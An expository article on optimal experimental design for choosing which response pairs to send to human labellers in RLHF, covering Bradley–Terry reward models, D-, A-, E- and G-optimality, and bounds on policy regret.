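# Choosing which preferences to collect: optimal-design criteria, policy regret and safety-critical errors

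## Preference labels, reward models and three ways to judge a data set

Preference-based training adjusts a language model using people's judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Developers use it because many qualities they want, such as tact or harmlessness, are hard to write down as a rule, while most people can compare two responses. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each comparison takes a person's time, and a model can generate far more pairs of responses than anyone will read, so someone has to choose which pairs people see. Statisticians have long studied this kind of choice, which they call optimal experimental design.

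### From prompt to policy

A policy, such as a language model, assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. RLHF usually starts from a reference policy, a model that developers have already trained on written demonstrations. Developers sample two or more responses to each prompt in a collection and show pairs of responses to labellers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a data set of conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries. One user asked for the name of the South African president. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, and that choice is a preference label. An AI judge can also supply labels, at much lower cost, but any bias in the judge enters the training signal.

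Developers next fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that scores response y to prompt x. Labels contain no scores, only choices, so the fit needs an assumption that links the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A one-point lead gives the better response a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance. The fitted reward model is the one that makes the observed labels most probable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled this approach up to video games and simulated robots. They added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people still make mistakes when the better option is obvious.

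The last step trains the policy to earn high reward. Unchecked, it would drift towards odd responses that the reward model happens to overrate, so the objective includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy π_ref:

J(π) = E_x [ E_{y∼π} r(x, y) − β KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the reference policy's, and β sets the price of departing from the reference. This KL-regularized objective has an exact optimum:

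π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, take the reference policy and multiply each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With β = 0.1, a response that scores 0.2 above another gains a factor of e², about 7.4, in its odds against the other.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this formula round. Solving it for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Two responses to the same prompt share the term with Z(x), so it cancels from the reward difference, and the Bradley–Terry probability then contains nothing but policies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly, minimizing over the labelled pairs the average of

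−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

with y_w the winning and y_l the losing response. The reward survives in implicit form, as the log-ratio. DPO saves a stage of training but needs the same labels, so the question of which pairs to label stays as it was.

Responses are cheap to generate, and sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 pairs, so a thousand such prompts make 120,000. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) point out in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that human labels often cost much more than further responses. Teams often assemble a whole batch of pairs before any labeller starts, because coordinating labellers is also expensive. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs on which several reward models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this did worse than random choice, and they said it would be better to aim to choose pairs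 by the expected value of information.

### What a set of comparisons reveals about the reward

Most theory assumes a reward that is linear in known features: r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y). The feature vector φ typically comes from the last hidden layer of a language model (4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B), and θ holds the unknown weights. For a pair of responses, define the comparison vector

z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′).

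The probability that y wins is then σ(θᵀz), and fitting the reward model becomes logistic regression on the vectors z. A label gives information about θ only in the direction of z. For example, if two responses are equally polite, no number of labels on that pair will give information about the weight on politeness.

Let the candidate pool contain pairs 1 to N. A design assigns each pair i a share λᵢ of the labelling budget, with the shares summing to one. Its information matrix is

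M(λ) = Σᵢ λᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ.

For any direction v in feature space, vᵀMv equals Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵀzᵢ)², the average squared difference between the labelled pairs along v. A large value means that the labels give a lot of information about θ in that direction, and zero means that they give none. Each pair adds at most one independent direction, so fewer than 4,096 distinct pairs give no information about some directions of a 4,096-dimensional θ.

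The exact Fisher information, the standard measure of how much information data provide about a parameter, multiplies each term by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance that the first response wins. This weight peaks at one quarter for an even contest and falls towards zero when the outcome is nearly certain, because a predictable label adds little information. The inverse of the weighted matrix, divided by the number of labels n, approximates the covariance of the estimate θ̂. Because the weights depend on θ, which is unknown before labelling, many papers use the unweighted M and absorb the difference into a constant, which can be large. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) bounds this constant by 2 + e^(2BL) + e^(−2BL), where B limits the length of θ and L the length of the feature vectors. The bound rises from below 10 at BL = 1 to above 400 at BL = 3.

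Suppose there are only two features, accuracy and courtesy, and a team buys 1,000 labels. The two responses differ only by one unit of accuracy in 900 of the pairs, and only by one unit of courtesy in the other 100. M is then diagonal with entries 0.9 and 0.1. If the two responses in each pair are about equally likely to be preferred, the standard error is about 0.07 for the weight on accuracy and 0.2 for the weight on courtesy.

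A confidence ellipsoid expresses the same thing as a guarantee. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ M (θ̂ − θ) ≤ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / n,

where d is the number of features and C depends on the bounds B and L. (If M has blank directions, they first add a small multiple of the identity matrix.) The parameters θ that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂, narrow where the labels probed well and long where they did not. A direction with a quarter of the information has twice the width. For any single quantity vᵀθ, such as the reward difference between two responses, the error is at most √(vᵀM⁻¹v) times the square root of the right-hand side. More labels shrink the whole ellipsoid, while the choice of pairs determines its shape.

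### Parameter error, policy regret and safety-critical errors

The best shape depends on what the labels are for. The simplest target is low parameter error, meaning a small distance between θ̂ and θ. It suits anyone who wants to know the reward itself or expects to reuse it for policies no one has thought of yet.

Policy regret is the true value of the best available policy minus the true value of the policy finally trained. It matters most to someone who only wants a good model. Researchers differ over what to count as value. Zhu and colleagues consider the policy that always picks the top-scoring response, and average its shortfall in true reward over prompts. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, use the shortfall on the worst prompt. Han and colleagues use the objective J, including its penalty, so they rank designs by the expected J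 of the policy that DPO produces from the labels.

The remaining target is to have few safety-critical errors. A safety-critical error is a mistake in the learned reward that lets the policy choose a response that exceeds the limit of acceptable harm, even if this happens rarely. Liu and colleagues observe that most current methods optimize averages, but high-stakes uses may need a guarantee, at a stated confidence level, that harmful responses stay below a threshold.

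These targets can favour different labels, as an invented example shows. A pharmacy is training an assistant for its customers, and every policy it might plausibly deploy ends each answer with the same advice to read the leaflet. The reward model overrates that advice by two points. The parameter error is large, but every candidate policy gains the same two points, so their ranking is unchanged and the pharmacy deploys the same policy it would have deployed without the error. Labels that corrected the mistake would reduce parameter error and change no decision. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a robot whose two sensible routes both collect the cherry. The argument holds only while policies without the advice are not serious candidates. If the reward model had underrated the advice badly enough,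 a policy that omitted it could have scored highest.

The pharmacy's assistant can have low average regret and still be dangerous. Suppose one question in 100,000 concerns a lethal combination of drugs, and the policy's answer to it is ten points worse than the best one. That adds 0.0001 to the average regret. A policy whose answers are all 0.01 points worse because they are slightly dull has a hundred times that regret and may harm nobody. Using the worst prompt instead of the average, as Scheid and colleagues do, would expose the bad answer. But falling short of the best response is different from causing harm, since a dull reply to a request for a poem may also score ten points below the best one.

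Regret can also stay high while the fit to the data looks good. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses and a fixed way of sampling the comparisons. The ellipsoid guarantee holds and the estimate converges in the distance defined by M, but the policy that picks the top-scoring response has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above one. This happens because the distance gives little weight to errors in directions that are rarely sampled, while the policy can pick a response whose score is high through lack of data. Liu and colleagues describe the general mechanism, in which optimization favours responses that the reward model overrates, and these may be rare or absent in the labelled data. In the four-response problem, regret falls at a rate of 1/√n under a pessimistic rule that scores each policy by the worst reward parameter in the confidence set.

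Benchmarks for reward models mostly report accuracy, the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. Accuracy is a poor stand-in for policy regret. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy is likely to produce. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores. In their experiments, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, a proxy reward whose scores varied more could train a better policy than the true reward did. Definitions of policy regret that assume a fully optimized policy do not account for slow training.

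### Regret at the end and regret along the way

Bandit theory, the study of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, uses "regret" in two senses, which Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) distinguish in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*. Cumulative regret is the total loss from every option tried during learning, while simple regret is the loss from the option recommended at the end. In a trial for a severe disease, each wrong treatment hurts a patient, so cumulative regret matters. A cosmetics firm testing creams before launch can try many poor formulas as long as it sells a good one, so simple regret matters.

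Preference collection before release resembles the cosmetics case. Scheid and colleagues write that "there is no harm for anyone" when a labeller rates a pair of bad responses. The two best responses are not always a useful pair to compare, because if they lie close together in feature space, z is short and the label provides almost no information. After release, a bad response reaches a user. Li and colleagues therefore use the final policy's shortfall for the training stage and cumulative regret for deployment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) minimizes cumulative regret and tracks the number of label requests separately.

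The two aims can conflict. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the smaller the cumulative regret an algorithm guarantees, the larger its simple regret must be on some problems. The best algorithms for cumulative regret keep its growth logarithmic in the number of trials, because they soon stop trying options that look inferior. Their simple regret then falls no faster than a power of the number of trials, whereas an algorithm that tries every option equally often makes it fall exponentially. This result applies to large budgets. With small or moderate ones, algorithms built for low cumulative regret can still recommend the better option. The conflict also does not appear in cruder worst-case bounds. After T labels, Li and colleagues obtain a final shortfall of order d√(κ/T) and a cumulative regret of order d√(κT), where κ is the curvature constant bounded earlier. Dividing the second by T gives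 the first. Policy regret, as used to judge a design, means the final shortfall.

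## D-, A-, E- and G-optimal designs for estimating the reward

One design rarely gives more information about θ in every direction than all the others. The budget is limited, so labeling one pair leaves one label fewer for another, which narrows the confidence ellipsoid in one direction and widens it in another. Statisticians therefore reduce the information matrix M to a single number and choose the design that optimizes it. D-, A-, E- and G-optimality each use a different number. All four measure how accurately the reward is estimated, and none refers to a policy.

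### Four measures of the ellipsoid

The ellipsoid has d axes, one for each eigenvalue μ of M, and the length of each axis is proportional to 1/√μ. Sagnol (2014), in *Information Criteria and confidence ellipsoids*, explains the first three criteria below geometrically.

| Criterion | The best design | What becomes as small as possible |
|---|---|---|
| D (determinant) | maximizes det M, the product of the eigenvalues | the volume of the ellipsoid |
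| A (average) | minimizes tr M⁻¹, the sum of the values 1/μ | the average variance of the estimated weights, or the diagonal of the box that encloses the ellipsoid |
| E (eigenvalue) | maximizes the smallest μ | the longest axis, or the largest variance of vᵀθ̂ over all directions v of length one |
| G (global) | minimizes the largest zᵢᵀM⁻¹zᵢ in the candidate pool | the variance of the least certain prediction of a reward difference |

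A small example separates them. A reward has three independent features, say accuracy, courtesy and caution, and the candidate pool has three pairs. The responses in pair 1 differ by one unit of feature 1 only, those in pair 2 by half a unit of feature 2, and those in pair 3 by a quarter of a unit of feature 3. To keep the arithmetic simple, people answer with a number: the true reward difference plus random noise of variance one. With shares λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ of n labels, M is diagonal with entries λ₁, λ₂/4 and λ₃/16, so the variances of the three estimated weights, multiplied by n, are

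1/λ₁, 4/λ₂ and 16/λ₃.

D-optimality maximizes the product λ₁λ₂λ₃, which is largest when the shares are equal. A-optimality minimizes the sum of the variances of the estimates, so the best shares are inversely proportional to the queries' strengths, in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. E-optimality minimizes the largest of these variances by making all three equal, which requires shares inversely proportional to the squares of the strengths, in the ratio 1 : 4 : 16. G-optimality minimizes the largest variance among the predicted reward differences in the pool. These variances are 1/λ₁, 1/λ₂ and 1/λ₃, because weaker queries also have smaller differences to predict, so equal shares are again optimal.

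| Design | Shares | Variances × n | Product | Sum | Largest | Worst prediction in the pool × n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and G | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3, 12, 48 | 1,728 | 63 | 48 | 3 |
| A | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 7, 14, 28 | 2,744 | 49 | 28 | 7 |
| E | 1/21, 4/21, 16/21 | 21, 21, 21 | 9,261 | 63 | 21 | 21 |

With 2,100 labels, the E-optimal design gives every weight a standard error of 0.10, while the D-optimal design gives standard errors of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.15. The A-optimal design needs a sixth more labels to match the volume of the D-optimal design's confidence ellipsoid, and the E-optimal design needs three quarters more. The D-optimal design needs 2.3 times as many labels to match the E-optimal design on the E-criterion.

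D, A and E belong to one family, which Sagnol attributes to the statistician Jack Kiefer. Each maximizes a power mean of the eigenvalues, with exponent 0 for D, −1 for A and −∞ for E. A lower exponent gives more weight to the weakest direction. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average of the eigenvalues, known as T-optimality, which Pukelsheim (2006) treats alongside the other three in *Optimal Design of Experiments*. In the example, T-optimality would put every label on pair 1 and leave two features unmeasured, which shows the risk of simply labelling the pairs whose responses differ most.

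### Why D and G agree

D and G share a row in the table because of a theorem. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that the following conditions on a design are equivalent:

- it maximizes det M;
- it minimizes the largest zᵢᵀM⁻¹zᵢ;
- the largest zᵢᵀM⁻¹zᵢ equals d, the number of features.

The result is surprising, since the volume of an ellipsoid and the worst prediction in a pool look like different concerns. But the proof is short, and Sagnol (2014), in *Kiefer-Wolfowitz Equivalence Theorem, Duality*, gives a readable version. Write gᵢ for zᵢᵀM⁻¹zᵢ. In any design, the average of gᵢ, weighted by the shares, is

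Σᵢ λᵢgᵢ = tr(M⁻¹ Σᵢ λᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ) = tr(I) = d.

The largest gᵢ cannot be below the average, d, under any design. Moving a small fraction of the budget to pair i changes log det M at the rate gᵢ − d. If the design is D-optimal, no such move can increase the determinant, so every gᵢ is at most d and the largest gᵢ reaches its lower bound. Conversely, if every gᵢ is at most d, no small move increases log det M, and because log det M is concave, no large move does either.

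The third condition makes it easy to check any design for D-optimality, by computing gᵢ for every pair and comparing the largest value with d. In the example, d is 3 and the largest gᵢ for the A-optimal design is 7, so that design is not D-optimal. Kiefer later derived similar checks for other criteria, including E, in *General Equivalence Theory for Optimum Designs (Approximate Theory)*. The condition for A-optimality is that zᵢᵀM⁻²zᵢ does not exceed tr M⁻¹ for any pair. For the A-optimal design in the example, both quantities equal 49 for all three pairs.

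The theorem also implies that, under the best design, the least certain prediction in the pool has variance d/n, however many pairs the pool holds. With 4,096 features and 100,000 labels with unit noise, the standard error of that prediction is 0.2. Another consequence, which Sagnol sets as an exercise, is that a D-optimal design never gives any pair more than 1/d of the labels, so with many features it spreads the labels over many pairs.

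This holds as stated only if the pool contains d linearly independent comparison vectors. Liu and colleagues give the example of a constant feature, which violates this condition because it cancels out of every z. If the comparison vectors span only m dimensions, the theorem applies within that space, with m in place of d.

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to questions with several answers. It represents each question as a matrix Aᵢ. When people rank the answers, the columns of Aᵢ are the feature differences between them. The trace of AᵢᵀM⁻¹Aᵢ replaces gᵢ, and its largest value over all questions is again d under the best design.

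G-optimality minimizes the largest prediction variance only over pairs in the pool. In the example, that variance is 3/n. But a policy may have to choose between two responses a full unit apart on feature 3. The pool has no such pair, and the predicted difference in reward has variance 48/n, sixteen times as large. If a team knows in advance that this comparison matters, it can use c-optimality, which minimizes vᵀM⁻¹v for a chosen v.

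### What happens when features change units

A programmer could measure feature 3 in quarter-units, so that the responses in pair 3 differ by 1 instead of 1/4. The weight θ₃ becomes a quarter as large, and every reward stays the same. The D- and G-optimal designs keep equal shares, but the A-optimal shares change from 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 to 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the E-optimal shares change from 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21 to 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

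Transforming the features by an invertible matrix X multiplies det M by (det X)² for every design, so the D-optimal ranking of designs does not change. The G-optimal ranking does not change either, because the transformation cancels in zᵀM⁻¹z. It does not generally cancel in the trace or the smallest eigenvalue, so the A- and E-optimal rankings can change. In *Optimality Criteria*, SAS lists this dependence on coding as a drawback of A-optimality in its statistical software, where D-optimality is also more common because it is easier to update.

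This matters a good deal for features from a language model, because nobody chose the scale of a hidden layer's coordinates to reflect what people care about. If we add a fourth feature that barely varies to the example, with a query strength of 0.01, the A-optimal design allocates 93% of the labels to it and the E-optimal design 99.8%, while the D-optimal design allocates 25%. The A- and E-optimal allocations may be worthwhile if differences in this feature will be large when the final policy is used, and absurd otherwise.

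D-optimality does not depend on the choice of units, but under it, halving the variance of a trivial weight counts the same as halving the variance of a vital one. A- and E-optimality make sense when the units are meaningful, for instance when an error of 0.1 in one weight does as much damage as the same error in another.

### D-optimality as expected information gain

Information theory leads to the same criterion by another route. Suppose θ has a normal prior distribution with covariance Σ₀, and answers are linear in θ with normal noise of variance one. After n labels, the posterior distribution is also normal, and its inverse covariance is Σ₀⁻¹ + nM. The entropy of a normal distribution, a measure of its uncertainty, is half the log-determinant of its covariance plus a constant. The expected information gain is the reduction in entropy:

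½ log det Σ₀ + ½ log det(Σ₀⁻¹ + nM).

The first term does not depend on the design, so maximizing the gain means maximizing the determinant in the second. *cvxoptdes* (2026), which describes a design package for R, calls the result a D-optimal augmented design, because the prior acts like data the team already has. The formula does not include the answers, so the team can calculate the gain exactly before anyone labels anything.

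The prior can completely change the design when there are few labels, but it hardly matters when there are many. If each of the three weights in the example has a prior variance of one, the first three labels should all go to pair 1, where an answer is most informative. With 27 labels, the best split across pairs 1, 2 and 3 is 15, 12 and 0. With 2,100 labels, it is 706, 703 and 691, close to the equal shares of ordinary D-optimality. With that many labels, the E-optimal design would yield about 1.2 bits less information than the best split, and the A-optimal design about a third of a bit less.

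Entropy differences do not depend on units, which also explains why D-optimality does not. *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems* (2011) derives Bayesian D-optimality from Shannon information and Bayesian A-optimality from a squared-error loss. The choice between them therefore depends on whether the loss is overall uncertainty in θ or the squared distance between θ̂ and θ. Outside the linear, normal case, the expected information gain usually has no closed-form expression, so researchers estimate it by simulation.

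### Computing a design

The D-optimal shares solve a convex optimization problem, so a search cannot get stuck at a design that is only locally best. General-purpose solvers handle moderate pools. For large ones, a common method is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which improves a design one pair at a time:

1. Start with any shares that make M invertible, such as equal ones.
2. Compute gᵢ = zᵢᵀM⁻¹zᵢ for every pair and find the pair k with the largest value.
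3. Multiply all shares by 1 − γ and add γ to the share of pair k, where γ = (g_k/d − 1)/(g_k − 1).
4. Repeat until the largest gᵢ is close enough to d.

The formula for γ gives the step size that raises the determinant most. In the example's E-optimal design, pair 1 has the largest gᵢ, 21, so the first step uses γ = 0.3 and changes the shares to 1/3, 2/15 and 8/15. The second step raises the share of pair 2 to 1/3. The largest gᵢ falls from 21 to 7.5, 3.9 and 3.35 over the first three steps, and approaches 3 with further steps.

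Starting from equal shares over a pool of N pairs, it takes at most on the order of d log log N + d/ε steps to bring the largest gᵢ within a fraction ε of d. The size of the pool therefore has little effect on the number of steps, but each step involves every pair. For 120,000 pairs and 4,096 features, updating all the values takes about half a billion multiplications. Mukherjee and colleagues used a general convex solver and found that computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of questions.

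They also show that equal shares can leave one feature's weight poorly estimated. In their three-feature example, people score two answers to each of 1,000 questions, and only one question has an answer that gives information about a certain feature. Random sampling gives that question about one label in 1,000. The D-optimal design gives it half the labels, which cuts the variance of that feature's weight by a factor of 500. The example is deliberately lopsided. In a pool whose comparison vectors have similar lengths and spread evenly over all directions, random sampling would already come close to the best determinant.

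The algorithm produces fractions, but a team must collect whole numbers of labels. Kiefer and Wolfowitz noted that rounding changes either criterion only by a factor of 1 plus a term of order 1/n. With 100 labels, the A-optimal shares in the example come to 14.3, 28.6 and 57.1 labels, and rounding them to 14, 29 and 57 raises the total variance by about 0.01%. Rounding needs more care when there are few labels. With ten labels, the E-optimal shares round to 0, 2 and 8, which leaves feature 1 with no labels.

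Rounding every share upwards avoids such gaps. Some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different pairs, so Mukherjee and colleagues can guarantee a total of at most n + d(d + 1)/2 labels. That allows up to six extra labels for three features, but 8.4 million for 4,096 features, which doesn't help anyone with a normal budget. Hendrych, Besançon and Pokutta (2023), in *Solving Optimal Experiment Design with Mixed-Integer Convex Methods*, instead treat the whole-number problem directly. When the budget is smaller than the number of features, the determinant of M is zero for every whole-number design, so it can't be used to compare them. Adding a prior, as in the formula for information gain, makes the designs comparable again.

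### How Bradley–Terry labels change the best design

Real preference labels name a winner and carry no score, so the exact information matrix includes the Bradley–Terry weights:

M(λ, θ) = Σᵢ λᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ,

where pᵢ = σ(θᵀzᵢ) as before. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.0475 when one response wins 95% of the time. Judged by this factor alone, one label at 50% is worth more than five at 95%. But pᵢ depends on θ, so the best design depends on the very thing that the labels should reveal.

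The equivalence theorem still holds if each zᵢ is multiplied by the square root of its factor, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The condition for D-optimality becomes pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢᵀM⁻¹zᵢ ≤ d for every pair. However, D-optimality no longer agrees with G-optimality for reward differences. Suppose that, in the example with three pairs, p is 0.95 for pair 1 and 0.5 for the others. The D-optimal shares are still a third each, and the predicted reward differences have variances of 63/n, 12/n and 12/n. A design that minimizes the largest of these variances would give pair 1 about 72% of the labels and bring all three to 29/n. Most of the labels would go to a pair whose winner is almost certain, because the size of that pair's reward difference is hard to learn.

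*Reviving The Classics* (2025), which applies these criteria to the last layer of a reward model, concludes that a good pair needs both a large difference in features and an uncertain outcome. These requirements conflict when there is only one feature. If the responses differ by z, the weight is θ, and the better response wins with probability p, the comparison gives z²p(1 − p) information about θ. This is largest at θz ≈ 2.4, where p ≈ 0.92. The outcome is most uncertain when z = 0, but comparing two identical responses gives no information about θ.

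With several features, two responses can differ greatly and still be about equally likely to be chosen, because their advantages can cancel, as when one is more accurate and the other more courteous. In *Utility Balance and Design Optimality in Logistic Models*, Schwabe, Graßhoff and colleagues found optimal designs of this kind, close to what they call utility balance, for problems in which one quantitative feature can vary without limit. The balance cannot be perfect in every pair, because if θᵀz were always zero, the labels would show how people trade one feature against another but not how strong their preferences are.

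The set of pairs worth labelling can change with θ. For four responses to one prompt, each with its own unknown reward, the D-optimal design labels all six pairs equally often if the rewards are equal. If the rewards are evenly spaced and more than about 1.06 points apart, so that each response beats the next at least 74% of the time, it compares only neighbours in the ranking and gives each of those three pairs a third of the labels. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) proves more generally that whenever a D-optimal design uses the smallest possible number of pairs, those pairs link the responses in a single chain.

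### Choosing a design without knowing θ

The simplest approach is to ignore the factor and use the unweighted M, as if both responses in every pair were equally likely to win. For the four evenly spaced responses, this design labels all six pairs equally. At a spacing of two points, it needs about 1.6 times as many labels as the best design to reach the same volume. The multiple approaches two as the spacing grows, because half the labels go to pairs that are not neighbours, which give almost no information. If all winning probabilities in a pool lie between 5% and 95%, the unweighted D-optimal design needs at most 5.3 times as many labels as the true optimum. This bound is the ratio of the factor's largest possible value, 0.25, to its smallest, 0.0475.

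Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object to this shortcut because the designs of Scheid and colleagues and of Mukherjee and colleagues rest on a linear approximation that Bradley–Terry labels usually violate, so those designs may not be optimal. The objection is correct, but a design that isn't optimal can still beat random choice by a comfortable margin.

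In a plug-in design, the team labels a pilot batch, fits θ̂, and computes the best design as though θ̂ were true. This works well if the pilot is good, but a poor pilot can make the design much less informative. With a single feature, for example, a team that believes θ = 1 will pick pairs that differ by 2.4 units. If θ is really 2, the better response in these pairs wins more than 99% of the time, and each label gives only 42% as much information as a label on the best pair.

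Sequential designs limit such mistakes by updating θ̂ as labels arrive. Let S be the information that the labels have accumulated so far. One more label on pair i multiplies det S by

1 + p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) zᵢᵀS⁻¹zᵢ,

so the next pair to label is the one with the largest value of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)zᵢᵀS⁻¹zᵢ. This is the choice that a Frank–Wolfe step would make, with the current estimate in place of θ. Liu, Shi and Sun prove that their version, which also chooses who should answer, becomes D-optimal as the number of labels grows. They allow batches, since few teams can refit a model after every answer.

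Adaptive designs have statistical as well as practical drawbacks. If a team fixes its design in advance and the noise is normal, the expected squared error of a single prediction is zᵀM⁻¹z/n. If earlier answers influence later choices, some selection rules make the squared error larger than this by a factor of order d, the number of features. Confidence intervals that ignore the adaptive selection may then be too narrow.

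A Bayesian design accounts for uncertainty about θ before any labels arrive. *Monotonic convergence of a general algorithm for computing optimal designs* (2009) describes this approach as maximizing the average of the criterion over a prior distribution for θ, whereas a locally optimal design maximizes it at one assumed value. In the single-feature case, a team that considers θ = 1 and θ = 2 equally likely, and averages the logarithm of the information, would choose pairs that differ by about 1.6 units. Each label then gives 81% of the best possible information if θ is 1, and 88% if it is 2. *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, by Glickman and Jensen, similarly uses prior information in designing paired comparisons. A leading application is tournament scheduling, where organizers often know a good deal about the players before the first game. For the D criterion, the average of log det M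 over the prior is still concave in the shares, so the Frank–Wolfe method still applies, although each step must average over many possible values of θ.

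## Preference collection with D- and G-optimal designs, and what it guarantees

Most of the theory of preference collection uses D- or G-optimality to prove a bound on policy regret, although neither criterion refers to a policy. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, count a 2023 paper by Mehta and colleagues among the first to treat the choice of prompts for RLHF as a bandit problem. Several groups turned to D- and G-optimal designs in 2024, and the work continues with papers such as *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026). Zhao and Jun object that both criteria ignore gaps. The designs are still attractive because a team can compute an unweighted design from feature vectors alone, before collecting any labels, and because a limit on the variance of the least certain comparison in the pool leads to a regret bound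 in a few lines of algebra.

### What random sampling can miss

Most RLHF projects draw prompts at random. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this fails. The example has N prompts, each with two responses, and a reward with two features. Every prompt but one has the comparison vector (1, 0), and the remaining prompt has (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are θ = α(1/2, √3/2), so the first response is better by α/2 on every prompt.

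If the team labels far fewer prompts than N, a random sample will almost certainly miss the odd one. All the labels then concern the first feature, and among weight vectors no longer than θ, (α, 0) fits them best. These weights rank the responses correctly on every ordinary prompt but wrongly on the odd one, where the policy loses α/2. Das and colleagues set α to 2 log(N − 1), which makes labelling errors very rare. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, the policy fails this way with probability at least 98% and loses 9.2 points of reward on the odd prompt.

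A G-optimal design would give the odd prompt half the labels, because the pool contains only two distinct comparison vectors. If all the labels again favoured the better response, the fit would recover θ exactly. But the failure of random sampling matters only if regret is measured on the worst prompt, since it adds less than 0.001 points to the average regret over the 10,000 prompts.

### Why a G-optimal design limits regret

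Scheid and colleagues give the argument in its simplest form. For any prompt x, let y⋆ be the truly best response, ŷ the response that the fitted reward model scores highest, and z = φ(x, y⋆) − φ(x, ŷ).

1. The regret on this prompt is the true reward difference, θᵀz.
2. Since ŷ has the highest estimated score, θ̂ᵀz is zero or negative. Subtracting it cannot make the regret smaller, so θᵀz ≤ (θ − θ̂)ᵀz. The regret is therefore at most the error in one estimated reward difference.
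3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the confidence ellipsoid, this error is at most a confidence factor, √(C(d + log(1/δ))), times the comparison's predicted standard deviation, √(zᵀM⁻¹z/n).
4. Nobody knows in advance which responses will turn out to be y⋆ and ŷ, so z could be any comparison between two responses to the same prompt. A G-optimal design keeps the predicted standard deviation of every such comparison at or below √(d/n).

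Multiplying the two limits gives

regret ≤ √(C · d · (d + log(1/δ)) / n),

which is roughly d/√n, and it holds on every prompt at once. For comparisons in the pool, a G-optimal design rules out the failure in Zhu and colleagues' four-response problem, so simply picking the top-scoring response becomes safe.

The argument works only if the reward is linear in known features, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the lengths of θ and the feature vectors are bounded. The pool must also contain every pair of responses that the policy might have to choose between. If a language model writes new responses after training, they may not be in the pool, in which case step 4 no longer applies.

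Scheid and colleagues turn the argument into an algorithm, ODPO. It computes an approximate design with the Frank–Wolfe method, sends the whole batch to labellers and fits the reward once. After T ≥ d² labels, the expected regret on the worst prompt is at most of order d/√T, up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that for any algorithm there is a problem with at least 16 features on which its regret is at least d·e⁻⁵/(4√T). So no other way of choosing pairs can improve on ODPO's worst-case rate by more than logarithmic factors.

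Scheid and colleagues' theorems show how regret grows with the number of features and falls with the number of labels, but the constants are too loose to help decide how many labels to buy. The theorems assume that θ and all feature vectors have length at most one, so regret cannot exceed 2. With 100 features, the upper bound on expected regret falls below 2 only after about 33 million labels, and is then still about 70,000 times the lower bound.

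A design fixed in advance can have a better rate on a finite pool. The confidence factor includes a d to cover every direction in feature space, but the argument only needs the directions that occur in the pool. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that, when people score answers, the logarithm of the number of vectors can replace this d. With 120,000 pairs and 4,096 features, that replaces 4,096 with about 12, and the regret bound shrinks to roughly √(12d/n). Scheid and colleagues' lower bound, by contrast, applies to a worst-case pool, which must be exponentially large in d.

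The whole pool of responses also has to be available at the start. Scheid and colleagues consider a version where a new set of responses arrives at each step and the algorithm must immediately pick a pair from it. For any algorithm, some sequence of response sets keeps the regret above a fixed level, no matter how long the process runs.

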